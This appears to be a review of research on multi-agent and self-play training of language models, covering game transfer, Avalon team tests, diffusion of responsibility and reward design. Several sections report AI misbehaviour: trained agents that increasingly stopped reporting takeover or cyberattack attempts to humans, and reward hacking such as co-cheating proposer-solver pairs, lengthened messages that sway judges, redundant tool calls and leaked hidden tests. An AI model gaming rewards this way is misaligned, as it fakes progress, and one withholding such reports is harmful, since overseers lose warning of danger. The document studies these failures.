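
*SPIRAL* attributes the transfer to an opponent that keeps improving. Training against random moves made the model collapse, and training against a fixed Mistral or Gemini model improved reasoning less than self-play did, which is good evidence that the choice of opponent matters. Throughout training, the model won between 50.9% and 52.3% of games against its own version from 16 steps earlier. These win rates are consistent with an opponent that improves with the model, but a model that had stopped improving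 would also win about half its games.

GPT-4.1 then searched 290 game records and 46,792 mathematics solutions for shared habits. Late in training, the game-playing model divided a problem into cases in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions. This overlap doesn't show that the model learned the habits from the games, because it had trained on many mathematics texts, which are full of case-by-case arguments, before it played any games.

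### Adding a cooperative game

Competitive games give a model no practice in helping others. In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B on two competitive games, tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker, and on a small version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Hanabi players can see their partner's cards but not their own, so they have to give each other hints. Both players earn 1 point when either plays a card correctly.

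A hint may pay off only after the partner's next move, so the method gives each turn its own advantage:

Rₖ = rₖ + rₖ₊₁ + … + r_K

Aₖ = Rₖ − mean(R)

Here rₖ is the reward that follows turn k, and Rₖ is the player's total reward from that turn to the end of the game. The mean is taken over all turns by players in the same position, which serves the same purpose as the separate averages in *SPIRAL*. Suppose a player takes three turns, followed by rewards of 0, 1 and 0. The values of Rₖ are then 1, 1 and 0. If the mean is 0.5, the advantages are +0.5, +0.5 and −0.5, whereas the simplest extension of GRPO would give all three turns the same advantage. The last turn gets a negative advantage even if the player made the best available move, because less reward remains late in a game. This adds noise but does not consistently favour the wrong move, since the same mean would be subtracted for any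 other move on that turn.

The trained model improved on more complex games it had not practised, by 28.7 percentage points on Leduc Hold'em, another poker game, and by 22.9 points on a larger version of Hanabi. Crediting individual turns mattered most for cooperation. An agent trained on the same three games with the advantage formula from *SPIRAL* scored 5.5 on the larger Hanabi, while the full method scored 36.8.

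Yuan and colleagues then put the model into two existing multi-agent systems without further training. In MAD, short for Multi-Agent Debate, agents argue opposite sides before a judge. In AutoGen, they work together on an answer. These are averages over seven mathematics and question-answering benchmarks:

| Games used in training | Alone | Debate (MAD) | Cooperation (AutoGen) |
|---|---|---|---|
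| None | 60.74 | 72.45 | 79.14 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 63.54 | 75.01 | 80.15 |
| Kuhn poker | 61.38 | 74.54 | 81.54 |
| Small Hanabi | 62.05 | 73.70 | 81.54 |
| All three | 62.79 | 75.96 | 82.15 |

Training on all three games added 3.5 points in debate and 3.0 in cooperation. The largest gains on single benchmarks were 10.0 points on AIME in AutoGen (three more correct answers out of 30) and 7.6 points on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, in MAD (15 more out of 198). An 8-billion-parameter model gained an average of 2.6 points in debate and 3.9 in cooperation, so the improvement is not limited to one model.

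The improvement could reflect better teamwork or just better reasoning. After training, the model's scores on AIME and GPQA-Diamond rose inside both systems but fell slightly when it worked alone, which suggests better teamwork. But solo scores are a poor baseline for team scores, because the solo tests used different scoring software and the two sets of scores could differ widely even before training. On AQUA, a multiple-choice mathematics test, the untrained model scored 40% alone and 81% in debate.

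Changes in the agents' mistakes give more direct evidence. In debates on GPQA-Diamond, failures between agents, such as ignoring another agent's input or drifting off the task, fell by 11.5 points, while failures such as bad formatting and repetition fell by about 7. In one AutoGen conversation, the trained agent's output mentioned that its partner had answered without the usual closing word and might be unsure. Yuan and colleagues compare this to reading the intention behind a hint in Hanabi, which is a reasonable interpretation of a single example.

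### Which part of the training transferred?

To separate the effect of the games from that of the advantage formula, Yuan and colleagues changed one at a time:

| Training | Debate (MAD) | Cooperation (AutoGen) |
|---|---|---|
| Full method, all three games | 75.96 | 82.15 |
| Full method, competitive games only | 75.24 | 80.34 |
| Formula from the earlier competitive method, all three games | 74.23 | 80.39 |

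Leaving out Hanabi lowered performance by 1.8 points in the cooperative system and 0.7 in debate. The researchers conclude that a model needs cooperative games for its skills to carry over to cooperative systems.

The evidence for this is thin. Three competition problems, two from AIME and one from a similar contest, account for 1.3 of the 1.8 points. More importantly, the model trained only on Kuhn poker, a competitive game, did exactly as well in AutoGen as the one trained only on Hanabi, a cooperative game. That should not have happened if cooperative practice were necessary. It is safer to conclude that a mixture of games worked better than any single one, and that both the games and the formula probably contributed.

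Fixed opponents again produced narrower skills. A model that practised tic-tac-toe against an expert program scored 88 at that game when it moved first, compared with 75 for the self-play model. But on the larger version of Hanabi it scored 12, compared with 30 for the self-play model. A model that practised Kuhn poker against a perfect opponent scored zero, the worst level observed, on every other game. This looks more like a general breakdown than an overly specialised strategy, so that run provides little evidence about how self-play produces transfer.

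### Does teamwork make a model more cooperative?

Avalon-M1-Mini learned to work in teams whose members all received the same score. Zarov and colleagues then tested it in games where each agent had its own payoff. They used copies of the model saved between steps 50 and 200 of reinforcement learning, so the results show how its behaviour changed after step 50 but not how it compared with the model before reinforcement learning.

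In a public goods game, each player decides how much to put into a pool, which grows before the players share it equally. Suppose four players have 10 tokens each and the game doubles the pool. If everyone gives everything, each ends with 20 tokens. But each token a player gives returns only 2/4 = 0.5 tokens to that player, so each does better by keeping its own tokens while the others give.

Avalon's agents contributed 49% of their tokens at step 50 and 81% at step 100. Contributions fell to 31% at step 150 and recovered to between 50% and 53% from step 186 onwards. The change over the whole period was not significant, so the fall after step 100 isn't evidence of a lasting loss of cooperation. The agents started generously at every stage, but from step 150 onwards nobody contributed in the final round in 71% of games, compared with 23% at step 100. When players could punish one another,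 contributions stayed between 94% and 97% throughout.

The trend was clearer in the stag hunt, where each of eight agents chooses between hunting stag and hunting hare. A stag hunt succeeds only if at least six agents join it, while a hare guarantees 4 tokens. The share choosing stag fell from 98% to 56%, and the average number of successful rounds fell from 2.97 to 1.47 out of three.

Caution in this game can feed on itself. An agent that chooses stag needs at least five of the other seven to do the same. If each does so independently with probability 0.98, success is almost certain. At 0.56, the probability is

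Σ (7 choose j) × 0.56ʲ × 0.44⁷⁻ʲ ≈ 0.34, for j = 5, 6, 7

and stag would have to pay about 12 tokens to match the certain 4. The real choices were not independent, however. Independent agents would reach six of eight in about 24% of rounds, and Avalon's groups succeeded in 49%. This would happen if some groups kept hunting together while others settled on hare.

The agents' reasoning fits this account. Later in training, the agents mentioned the safety of the guaranteed payoff more often but did not use more openly selfish language. One agent noted that only four had joined the previous hunt, which was not enough, and took the hare again.

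In some other games, agents became less hostile or did not change. In a contest between two groups, agents spent 56% of their tokens against the other group at step 50, about 2% at steps 150 to 165, and 10% to 12% near the end. They kept much of what they saved and never gave more than 1% to a pool that benefited both groups. In a shared fishery, they asked for 1.00 to 1.06 times the sustainable catch at every stage, and the fish stock never collapsed.

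Zarov and colleagues conclude that cooperation came to depend more on enforcement and on payoffs within the game. This is consistent with the training, because teammates who share one score can't gain by harming one another and so get no practice in deciding whom to trust when interests conflict. But the model wasn't compared with one trained alone on the same tasks, and Jha and colleagues add that the Avalon experiments don't separate the effects of reinforcement learning from those of the earlier imitation training. The tests therefore can't show that the shared reward caused the changes.

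### Refusing without reporting

A second set of tests measured whether agents would commit a harmful act and whether they would tell a human about the problem. Zarov and colleagues ran each of three scenarios 30 times with each of ten saved versions of the model, for 300 runs per scenario. In the first, agents could take control away from a human committee. In the second, engineers were asked to sign a doctored safety report. In the third, agents controlled by the researchers pressed the others to join a cyberattack that would help them pass an evaluation.

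| Scenario | Harmful act | Reported to humans at step 50 | Later reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | No agent took control | All runs | At most 7% of runs from step 100 |
| Doctored report | At least 99% of engineers refused to sign at every stage | 68% of engineers | 36–38% at steps 165–170, 68% at step 190, 53% at step 200 |
| Cyberattack | No agent joined | 77% of runs | 20% at step 100, 0–3% from step 150, none from step 186 |

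The refusals are reassuring, but they don't rule out rare failures. If every run had the same chance p of a takeover, the probability of seeing none in 300 runs would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is below 5% only when p exceeds about 1%. Under that assumption, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. For a single version of the model, with only 30 runs, it could be almost 10%.

Reporting fell and stayed lower in the takeover and cyberattack scenarios. In the doctored-report scenario, it fell and then recovered, and the difference between steps 50 and 200 was not statistically significant.

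In the cyberattack tests of versions from steps 50 to 180, a copy of Avalon from step 150 played the agents that applied the pressure. That copy was not running during the last three tests, at steps 186, 190 and 200, so the version being tested played those agents instead. The switch can't explain the collapse in reporting, which had already happened by step 150, but it might explain a later drop in how often agents considered alerting the evaluators. At least one agent considered it in 97% to 100% of runs up to step 180, but in only 90% at steps 186 and 190 and 70% at step 200.

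Zarov and colleagues suggest that reporting declined because training never rewarded agents for contacting anyone outside the team, but they say they did not test this. The explanation is plausible because reporting takes time away from the task, but it doesn't explain why engineers started reporting again after step 170 without any such reward. The decline also may not depend on teams, since earlier work found that single agents report less when a task is complex or offers other ways to respond. A direct test would reward outside reporting in some training tasks and check whether it returned in others. Zarov and colleagues plan to experiment with such rewards.

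### When nobody owns the problem

In another of the Avalon tests, eight agents share an air supply that will last long enough for only six, so two have to leave. Up to step 190, enough agents left in time in all 270 runs, but at step 200, too few did in two of the 30 runs. The crew drew lots, most of the agents chosen declined to go, and nobody volunteered to replace them. One of those chosen wrote that it would go if the group thought it should, but the group waited too. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, in which people are less likely to act when others could act instead.

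In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied five of Anthropic's Claude models without training them as teams. They compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. The manager divided the work, and the programmers couldn't message one another.

In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost below about $1,000. These goals conflict. If the program treats n of the 100 test patients, the average cost is

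(4,000n + 500(100 − n)) / 100 = 500 + 35n

so the budget allows only 14 treatments. Since 28 patients had sepsis, a program within budget would miss at least half of them. In a second task, the agents wrote a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation. The table shows how many percentage points safer the single agent's program was than the team's:

| Model | Sepsis cases caught | Misinformation avoided |
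|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59.5 | 3.1 |
| Opus 4.7 | 35.7 | 16.6 |
| Opus 4.6 | 34.8 | 12.0 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.9 | 13.8 |
| Opus 4.1 | 4.7 | 14.6 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. So a developer can't predict how a team will behave from how the model behaves alone, or from how a team behaves on another task.

Diffusion of responsibility could cause the gap in two ways. A programmer agent responsible for one module may never run the finished program and so never see the harm, or it may see the harm and leave another agent to fix it. Srinivasan and colleagues had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the whole program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams did all three less often than the single agent, even though a team has nine agents that could do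 them.

The researchers then estimated how much of the sepsis gap these behaviours could account for. Averaged across models, the single agent scored 24.1 points higher than the team. Among runs that matched on testing, noticing and fixing, the estimated difference was only 3.9 points, so the three behaviours account for about 84% of the gap. This doesn't prove that they caused it, because the agents chose whether to test and fix. The model that labelled the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, although it had to support every label with a quotation. On the recommender, the same behaviours accounted for only 16% of the gap, which was not statistically significant.

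### Which team designs helped?

Srinivasan and colleagues tried several ways to make the teams safer. These are the average gains over the ordinary team, in percentage points, with the single agent for comparison:

| Design | Sepsis | Recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Written safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| One programmer named as safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
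| Safety lead and specification | 31.8 | 8.5 |

The safety lead was responsible for the finished program and could change any part of it. On the sepsis task, most of the safety lead's benefit was linked to more testing and fixing. The specification, which the manager wrote before dividing the work, barely changed testing and fixing but probably made the programmers more cautious. Combining the safety lead with the specification was the most reliable design, though it didn't fully close the gap on the recommender. On a separate task of writing consulting proposals, Opus 4.1 teams with an independent ethics lead scored higher than the single agent on ethical conduct.

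Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably close the gap, and neither did having agents review one another's work, even when they were told to look for safety problems. The growth of peer review in Avalon's teams therefore does not necessarily mean that they became safer.

A higher score does not always mean a better decision. A program that treats every patient catches every case of sepsis, but at four times the target cost. When a team with a safety lead outscores the single agent, the team may have become more responsible or just more cautious.

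Diffusion of responsibility alone also can't explain why Avalon's agents stopped reporting, because they worked in groups at every stage of the tests. Training may have made them more inclined to leave outside problems to others. Giving one agent the job of contacting humans would test that idea, and the results with safety leads suggest it could help.

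## How do task-setters and solvers come to reward each other's errors?

A solver that earns reward for matching the proposer's answers also earns it for matching the proposer's mistakes. *False Frontiers* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in Dr. Zero, a search agent that trains on questions it writes itself. The proposer and solver increasingly agreed on wrong answers, so their reward rose without their answers becoming more correct. The paper calls this co-cheating, though the term doesn't imply intent.

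### How a wrong answer earns reward

In *Dr. Zero*, Yue, Upasani and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model, a proposer and a solver, both of which could search Wikipedia. The proposer starts from a source document, looks up related ones, and writes a question and an answer. The solver sees only the question, and the proposer's answer becomes the pseudo-label. A 3-billion-parameter model trained without human-written questions averaged 32.6% on seven question-answering benchmarks, about the same as Search-R1 (32.7%), an agent trained with them.

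The solver attempts each question five times. If k of its answers match the label, the proposer earns

r = (5 − k)/4 if 0 < k < 5, and r = 0 otherwise,

plus a separate reward for correct formatting. One match therefore earns 1, two earn 0.75, three earn 0.5 and four earn 0.25. The formula is meant to favour questions that are hard but solvable, but it can't tell a hard question from a wrong label.

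Suppose a document says a bridge opened in 1932, but the proposer writes 1923. If all five of the solver's attempts answer 1932, k is 0 and the proposer earns nothing. But if one attempt also answers 1923, the proposer earns the full reward. The solver's rewards are then 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, so GRPO gives the wrong attempt an advantage of +2 and each of the four right attempts −0.5. Training therefore reinforces the error in both models.

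If each attempt matches the label independently with probability p, the proposer's expected reward is

(5/4) × [(1 − p) − (1 − p)⁵]

which peaks at about 0.67 when p is about one third. An error that the solver repeats a third of the time is therefore worth as much to the proposer as a correctly labelled question of ideal difficulty. The zero at k = 0 protects against wrong labels only while the solver doesn't share them. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that this rule, together with an instruction to base answers on the sources, reduces wrong labels without eliminating them.

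### What the audit found

Chen and colleagues ran Dr. Zero for three rounds with models of 4 and 9 billion parameters. They saved every source document, label and set of five answers used for the proposer's reward. After training, another model, GPT-6 Astra, worked out an answer from each source document and judged the label and the solver's answers against it. The audit compares each label with each of the five answers and uses these measures:

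- Label correctness is the share of labels that are right.
- Solver correctness is the share of the solver's answers that are right.
- Agreement is the share of answers that match the label, which is all that the training process can observe.
- False agreement is the share of all label–answer pairs in which both give the same wrong answer.
- Lost credit is the share of pairs in which the solver is right but the label is wrong.

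These definitions imply that

agreement − solver correctness = false agreement − lost credit

so agreement overstates the solver's accuracy once false agreement exceeds lost credit. In the first round, false agreement was only 0.4% for the smaller model and 0.3% for the larger one, and wrong labels more often cost the solver credit. By the third round, false agreement had reached 6.1% and 8.8%. About a quarter of the labels were wrong by then, and the solver repeated a wrong label roughly a quarter of the time with the smaller model and a third of the time with the larger one.

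The auditor was a language model, and it reached a verdict in only about 86% of cases. The remaining cases may be harder, so the true error rate could be higher. If the questions became harder in later rounds, the auditor may also have marked more right answers wrong, and some of the measured rise in errors would be an artefact.

### Why checking the labels helped little

Chen and colleagues first tried checking each label before training on it. In multi-sample verification, the model being trained answered each question six times without seeing the proposer's answer, three times with the source document and three times without. If at least two answers in each set agreed, and the two majorities matched, that answer became the label. Otherwise, the system discarded the question. This lowered false agreement only from 6.1% to 5.7% and from 8.8% to 7.2%, and used about 90% more compute.

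Repeated checks by one model can catch its occasional errors, but not errors it makes most of the time. Suppose the model gives a particular wrong answer with probability 0.2, independently each time. At least two of three answers are then wrong in 10.4% of cases, and two such sets of three both have a wrong majority in about 1%. If the probability is 0.8, these figures rise to 89.6% and 80%. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that wrong majorities are much more common on harder questions, and explains how training on them makes the same wrong answers even more likely.

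Verification also leaves the feedback loop in place, because any wrong label that passes the check trains the solver, which later scores new questions about the same document.

### A solver that has never trained on the source

CrossFit, the main remedy that Chen and colleagues propose, breaks that loop. It permanently assigns each source document to group A or group B and trains two extra solvers, one on questions from each group. Each extra solver then scores the proposer's new questions from the other group. If the bridge document is in group A, the solver trained on group B has never learned the label 1923. It will probably find 1932, so the proposer gets no reward for repeating its error. The main solver still trains on all the questions.

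The table gives percentage results after three rounds for the smaller and larger model. Solver correctness is for whichever solver scored the questions, and search accuracy is the main solver's average on seven public benchmarks.

| Training | Label correctness | Agreement | Solver correctness | False agreement | Search accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. Zero | 74.7 / 73.7 | 71.0 / 75.2 | 66.9 / 68.9 | 6.1 / 8.8 | 40.0 / 42.8 |
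| With verification | 74.7 / 77.0 | 74.5 / 78.8 | 70.8 / 72.7 | 5.7 / 7.2 | 40.7 / 43.6 |
| With CrossFit | 81.9 / 85.1 | 67.9 / 70.9 | 68.6 / 71.2 | 3.0 / 3.7 | 48.8 / 51.2 |
| With both | 84.3 / 87.8 | 70.8 / 73.2 | 72.7 / 75.4 | 2.0 / 1.7 | 49.1 / 51.5 |

CrossFit raised search accuracy by 8.8 and 8.4 points over Dr. Zero. These scores don't depend on the auditor, so they are the best evidence that the method helps. CrossFit used 72% and 79% more computing, but verification used even more and gained less than one point, so extra computing is unlikely to explain CrossFit's gains.

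To find out why false agreement fell, Chen and colleagues had differently trained solvers answer the same 3,000 saved questions, with the same labels:

| Solver that answered the questions | False agreement, 4B | False agreement, 9B |
|---|---|---|
| As in Dr. Zero | 5.8% | 7.3% |
| Extra solver trained on the same sources | 6.4% | 8.7% |
| Extra solver trained on all the data | 5.8% | 6.9% |
| Two solvers, questions split at random | 5.0% | 6.2% |
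| Two solvers, questions split by source | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Split by source, half the extra training | 0.5% | 0.2% |

Adding a second solver did little by itself to reduce false agreement. Splitting the questions at random also did little, because questions about the same document can land in both groups. Only splitting them by source nearly eliminated false agreement, which is strong evidence that solvers learn a document's wrong labels and repeat them on later questions about it.

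The link from false agreement to search accuracy is less clear, because it would be surprising for a drop of 3 to 5 points in false agreement to raise accuracy by more than 8 points. The proposer also learned to write questions with better labels, which probably helped, but the replay of saved questions can't show how much. False agreement stayed at 3.0% and 3.7% in the full training runs, well above the level in the replay. Two solvers can share errors from pretraining or from overlapping documents, and the proposer may learn to write questions that exploit them.

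### Other ways to make the checker independent

In *SearchMaster*, Tan, Cao and colleagues (2026) check each question with a frozen copy of the starting model, which keeps its original errors but can't pick up new ones during training. They also question success rate as a measure of difficulty, because a solver can fail at a simple lookup. Their proposer gets a higher reward when every successful attempt needed many searches.

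A checker can also lose its independence by looking at the answer it is meant to judge. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) trained a model on school mathematics using its own verdicts as the reward, with no reference answers and a format that suppressed reasoning. The share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. A panel of judges from three model families still accepted 55% of the wrong answers, even though approval had to be unanimous. Requiring the judge to commit to its own answer first reduced the share of wrong answers it accepted from 71.9% to 1.2%.

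Dr. Zero's solver already answers without seeing the label, but that precaution is not enough, because the solver may have learned the same mistake from earlier training on the same source.

### Is it better to filter tasks or to fix the reward?

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) argue that the choice of tasks matters more than the reward. Their solver predicts the output of programs the proposer writes, as in *Absolute Zero*. A filter, called a gate, admits a program only if it runs and gives the same output twice. The solver earns reward either for the correct output or for agreeing with its other attempts. The proposer earns more when the solver fails, and failure is judged against either the true output or the output the proposer claimed.

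The tests covered Python and a small artificial language in which every valid expression has exactly one whole-number answer. Before training, accuracy was about 14% in Python and 53% in the artificial language.

| Filter | Proposer's reference | Solver's reward | Python | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | True output | Correctness | 71% | 61% |
| On | True output | Agreement | 67% | 63% |
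| On | Own claim | Agreement | 67% | 60% |
| Off | True output | Correctness | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | Own claim | Correctness | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | True output | Agreement | 0.2% | 38% |
| Off | Own claim | Agreement | 0.7% | 18% |

Every run improved with the filter on, even when the solver was rewarded only for agreeing with itself, but every Python run collapsed when the filter was off. Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict filter is enough for stability and that no reward they tested is enough without one.

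The second half of that conclusion is too strong. In the artificial language, rewarding correctness kept accuracy near its starting level without a filter, while rewarding agreement did not. Unfiltered Python programs can print something different each time they run, so their "correct" outputs were unreliable. The filter also checks each program against the outside world by running it. A search agent has no equivalent check, because no program can confirm that a question about a document has one clear answer.

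Pu and colleagues also report the paradoxical result that, in Python without a filter, solvers rewarded for agreement collapsed faster when the proposer's reward used true outputs. They suggest that such a proposer writes cleaner tasks, which make it easier for the solver's attempts to converge on a wrong answer. But in the artificial language, the run with true outputs ended at 38% and the one without them at 18%, so the effect may not be general.

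Weakening the filter harmed training before test scores fell noticeably. When the filter let through 5% of the programs it should have rejected, the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy in training grew from 16 to 44 points, but test accuracy fell only from 67.4% to 66.8%. When it let through 40%, accuracy on the practised task was 0.4%, while the average over a wider set of tests was still slightly above its starting level. Regularly checking a sample of rewarded answers against the truth would therefore give an earlier warning than benchmark averages.

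### When the proposer keeps asking the same questions

Even with a perfect filter, which can reject bad tasks but can't produce new ones, fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks entered the training data late in the run, and learning stalled.

*Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (Dineen, RRV et al., 2026) studied this narrowing in R-Zero, a method that rewards the proposer when the solver's answers disagree. Most of the narrowing happened between the first and second rounds. Measures of repeated wording missed it because the proposer kept rewording a small set of questions.

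One remedy, vocabulary dropout, stops the proposer from using a random part of its vocabulary in each batch of questions. Each token stays available with probability α, except for a few formatting tokens that are always available. If α is 0.75, a template that needs ten different tokens from the rest of the vocabulary is usable in only 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 6% of batches, so the proposer can't rely on it. The proposer could still reword the same problem, so the method encourages different questions but doesn't guarantee them.

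With 8-billion-parameter models, vocabulary dropout raised the solver's average on six mathematics benchmarks from 39.4 to 43.8. Much of that gain came from small competition sets with noisy scores, and accuracy on MATH500 fell slightly. With 4-billion-parameter models, the same setting lowered the average from 38.3 to 36.5, while a milder one, with α at 0.85, raised it to 39.3. In a more convincing separate test, Dineen and colleagues trained a fresh model only on problems whose answers another model had confirmed. It averaged 41.3 with problems written under vocabulary dropout and 38.2 with problems written without it.

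More variety did not make the labels more accurate. The share of problems labeled with correct answers fell in every version, from between 56% and 81% in the first round to between about 32% and 39% in the last. The reward still did not distinguish hard problems from badly written ones.

### What can formal verification cover?

For some tasks, a program can prove that a solution is right. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses Verus, a tool that checks programs written in a subset of the language Rust. The proposer writes a specification, which states mathematically what inputs a function accepts and what its output must satisfy. The solver writes the function and any steps needed for the proof. Verus accepts the function only if it meets the specification for every permitted input, whereas ordinary tests cover only selected inputs. The learned verifiers in UnifiedPlayers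 don't guarantee that a solution is correct.

The solver trains only on accepted programs, so it can't earn credit by matching a wrong label. The proposer earns no reward. It sees earlier specifications, each marked with the solver's success rate, and writes a new one at a requested difficulty.

Wilf and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model, starting from 274 problems and adding self-generated ones, and tested it on two other sets. It solved 25.3% of one and 16.2% of the other on the first attempt, while a model trained only on the original problems solved 11.0% of each. When the solver trained on all its programs, verified or not, its scores fell to 11.3% and 7.8%, so the self-generated problems brought no real benefit without verification.

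Verus guarantees only that a program meets its specification. If a specification for a sorting function requires only that the output be in order, a function that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Verus also rejects some correct programs because it can't find a proof, so Wilf and colleagues had the solver imitate accepted programs and didn't penalise it for rejected ones.

Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026), in *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, showed how a misreading persists when Python computes the answers. They trained a model to read "at most n" as "less than n", then had it write task descriptions and the programs that produced the answers. The programs repeated the misreading in all 1,302 tasks the researchers checked. Training on those answers never raised the rate of correct readings above 3%. When a version of the model without the planted error wrote the programs,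 the rate reached 23% to 58% after three rounds.

Correct labels did not always fix the solver's errors, either. The researchers planted a second error, counting the "k-th smallest" item from zero, which the model made on nearly every attempt. Training used only tasks on which between one and seven of eight attempts matched the label, so it discarded most of the tasks that could have corrected the error. In one run, six rounds lowered the error rate only from 100% to 96%. Dr. Zero's reward rule has the same weakness, because it gives the proposer nothing for a correct label that the solver never matches.

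A proof checker does not ensure that a task is worth practising. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained models to prove theorems in the formal language Lean, which checked every proof. Over a long run, the model that proposed theorems began to make them needlessly complicated, and more than 80% ended in a string of alternatives joined by "or". Adding a model that scored each theorem for relevance and clarity prevented this. The researchers estimate that self-play with this scoring model would eventually solve 7% more of the target problems than ordinary reinforcement learning.

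In principle, the approach of Wilf and colleagues works for any task with a checker that never accepts a wrong solution, but they tested it only on short programs. Lean can serve as the checker for mathematics already written in formal language. The approach doesn't cover most questions for a search agent, because whether a document supports an answer depends on what its sentences mean.

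## How do teams of agents game their reward?

Reward hacking is earning reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, and co-cheating is one form of it. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* lists five forms that occur in agent teams. Free-riding comes from a shared score, and creating sub-agents that have nothing to do comes from bonuses for parallel work. The other three come from rewards for calling tools, sending messages and winning a model's approval. The survey reports that researchers have directly measured at least two of the five, but doesn't identify which.

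### Rewards for tool calls

A bonus for tool calls encourages agents to use their tools, but it also pays for redundant calls. *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (2025) gives a single agent such a bonus on top of its reward for the outcome. Leaving out a small reward for formatting, the sum is

R = R_outcome + min(1, 0.1n)

where R_outcome is 1 for success and −1 for failure, and n is the number of turns with a valid tool call. The cap keeps the bonus from outweighing the outcome, since a failed attempt earns at most 0 and a successful one earns at least 1.

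The cap is not enough when every attempt succeeds. Suppose four successful attempts use 2, 2, 2 and 10 tool-calling turns. Their rewards are 1.2, 1.2, 1.2 and 2.0, and ordinary GRPO converts these into advantages of −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and +1.73. Training then favours the attempt with the most turns, even if eight of them were pointless. Halving the bonus would not change these advantages, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards.

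The survey describes a fix that makes the tool reward depend on the task's outcome. That removes the bonus from failed attempts, but it wouldn't help in this example. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) uses a penalty instead. One of its rewards relies on a model's judgment of whether the agent kept fixing and retrying its work, and an agent could satisfy the judge by running the same test repeatedly. A program therefore deducts 1 for steps that match known patterns, such as repeated commands or commands that do nothing. The penalty never adds reward, so agents can't increase their reward by triggering it.

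These papers describe safeguards against useless calls but don't report how often agents make them. The best evidence that the problem arises in teams comes from the training of Avalon-M1-Mini. Zarov and colleagues repaired 11 environments with badly designed rewards, including some where reward grew with the number of tool calls.

### Rewards for messages

When a judge scores each message, agents can increase their reward by writing more. The survey reports this in debate systems but gives no rates. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect. One model played two roles, a generator that solved mathematics problems and a critic that argued against the solution. A weaker model, frozen throughout training, voted eight times on whether the answer was right. The generator's reward was the share of votes in its favour and the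 critic's was the remaining share, so the two were opponents rather than teammates.

In early runs without a word limit, the critic's messages grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured longer text. Kenton and colleagues then tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, with a penalty proportional to the excess. The limits stopped the critic from dominating but left it less room to explain a subtle error. The experiment shows that agents lengthen messages for reward, but each debate had a fixed number of turns, so it doesn't show whether they would also add rounds.

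*Beyond Solo and Consistency* (2026) proposes a reward that should discourage extra rounds. Each agent decides whether to keep or cut a communication link. If its answer is already right, it receives *a* for cutting the link and *ka* for keeping it if the answer stays right, where *k* is between −1 and 1. It receives 2*a* if communication corrects a wrong answer and −2*a* if communication spoils a right one. This reward requires tasks with known answers.

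The reward a is larger in later rounds, which could create a new loophole. An agent that holds the right answer and cuts a link in each of two rounds earns a₁ + a₂. An agent that loses the right answer in the first round and recovers it in the second earns 2a₂ − 2a₁, which is more if a₂ is over three times a₁. So a has to grow slowly from round to round.

### A verifier that stops being reliable

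A language-model verifier can become less reliable as the team gets better at satisfying it. The survey calls this verifier collusion. It describes a verifier and team from the same model family drifting together, but gives no figures.

Kenton and colleagues measured a related failure with a verifier that could not drift, because they had frozen it. When they trained the generator without a critic, its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. They tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

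MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP and FP are the numbers of right and wrong answers the judge accepts, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and right answers it rejects. Perfect verdicts give a score of 1, and verdicts unrelated to the truth give about 0.

Suppose a generator solves 70 of 100 math problems both before and after training. Before training, the judge accepts 65 right answers and 5 wrong ones, so the average reward is 0.70 and the coefficient is 0.76. After training, the judge accepts 68 right answers and 24 wrong ones. The average reward rises to 0.92 even though the generator is no better at math, and the coefficient falls to 0.29.

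Adding the critic kept the judge reliable for much longer. It also raised the generator's peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% when a program checked the answers. But the debate runs had a quarter of the learning rate and used only half of each batch for the generator's solutions, so the judge may have stayed reliable longer partly because training was slower.

Joint drift, in which the verifier changes along with the team, is less well documented. One fix is to use verifiers from different model families, but the survey describes this as brittle. Zhou's results support that concern, since a panel of judges from three families still accepted many wrong answers. A more robust fix is to train the verifier on something other than a model's judgments, such as the results of a proof checker.

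### What did the audit of Avalon's training find?

Zarov and colleagues searched Avalon's rollouts for reward hacks every one to three days, checking 10,000 to 100,000 sessions each time. They looked for suspicious commands and for large groups of sessions with exactly the same score. They also rebuilt the work from the three best sessions in each environment to see how it had earned its score. In total, they made 305 fixes across 114 collections of environment code, some of them for faults that were not hacks.

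| Kind of hack | How it earned reward | Environments repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked reference | Feedback or error messages revealed the answer or the hidden tests | 60 |
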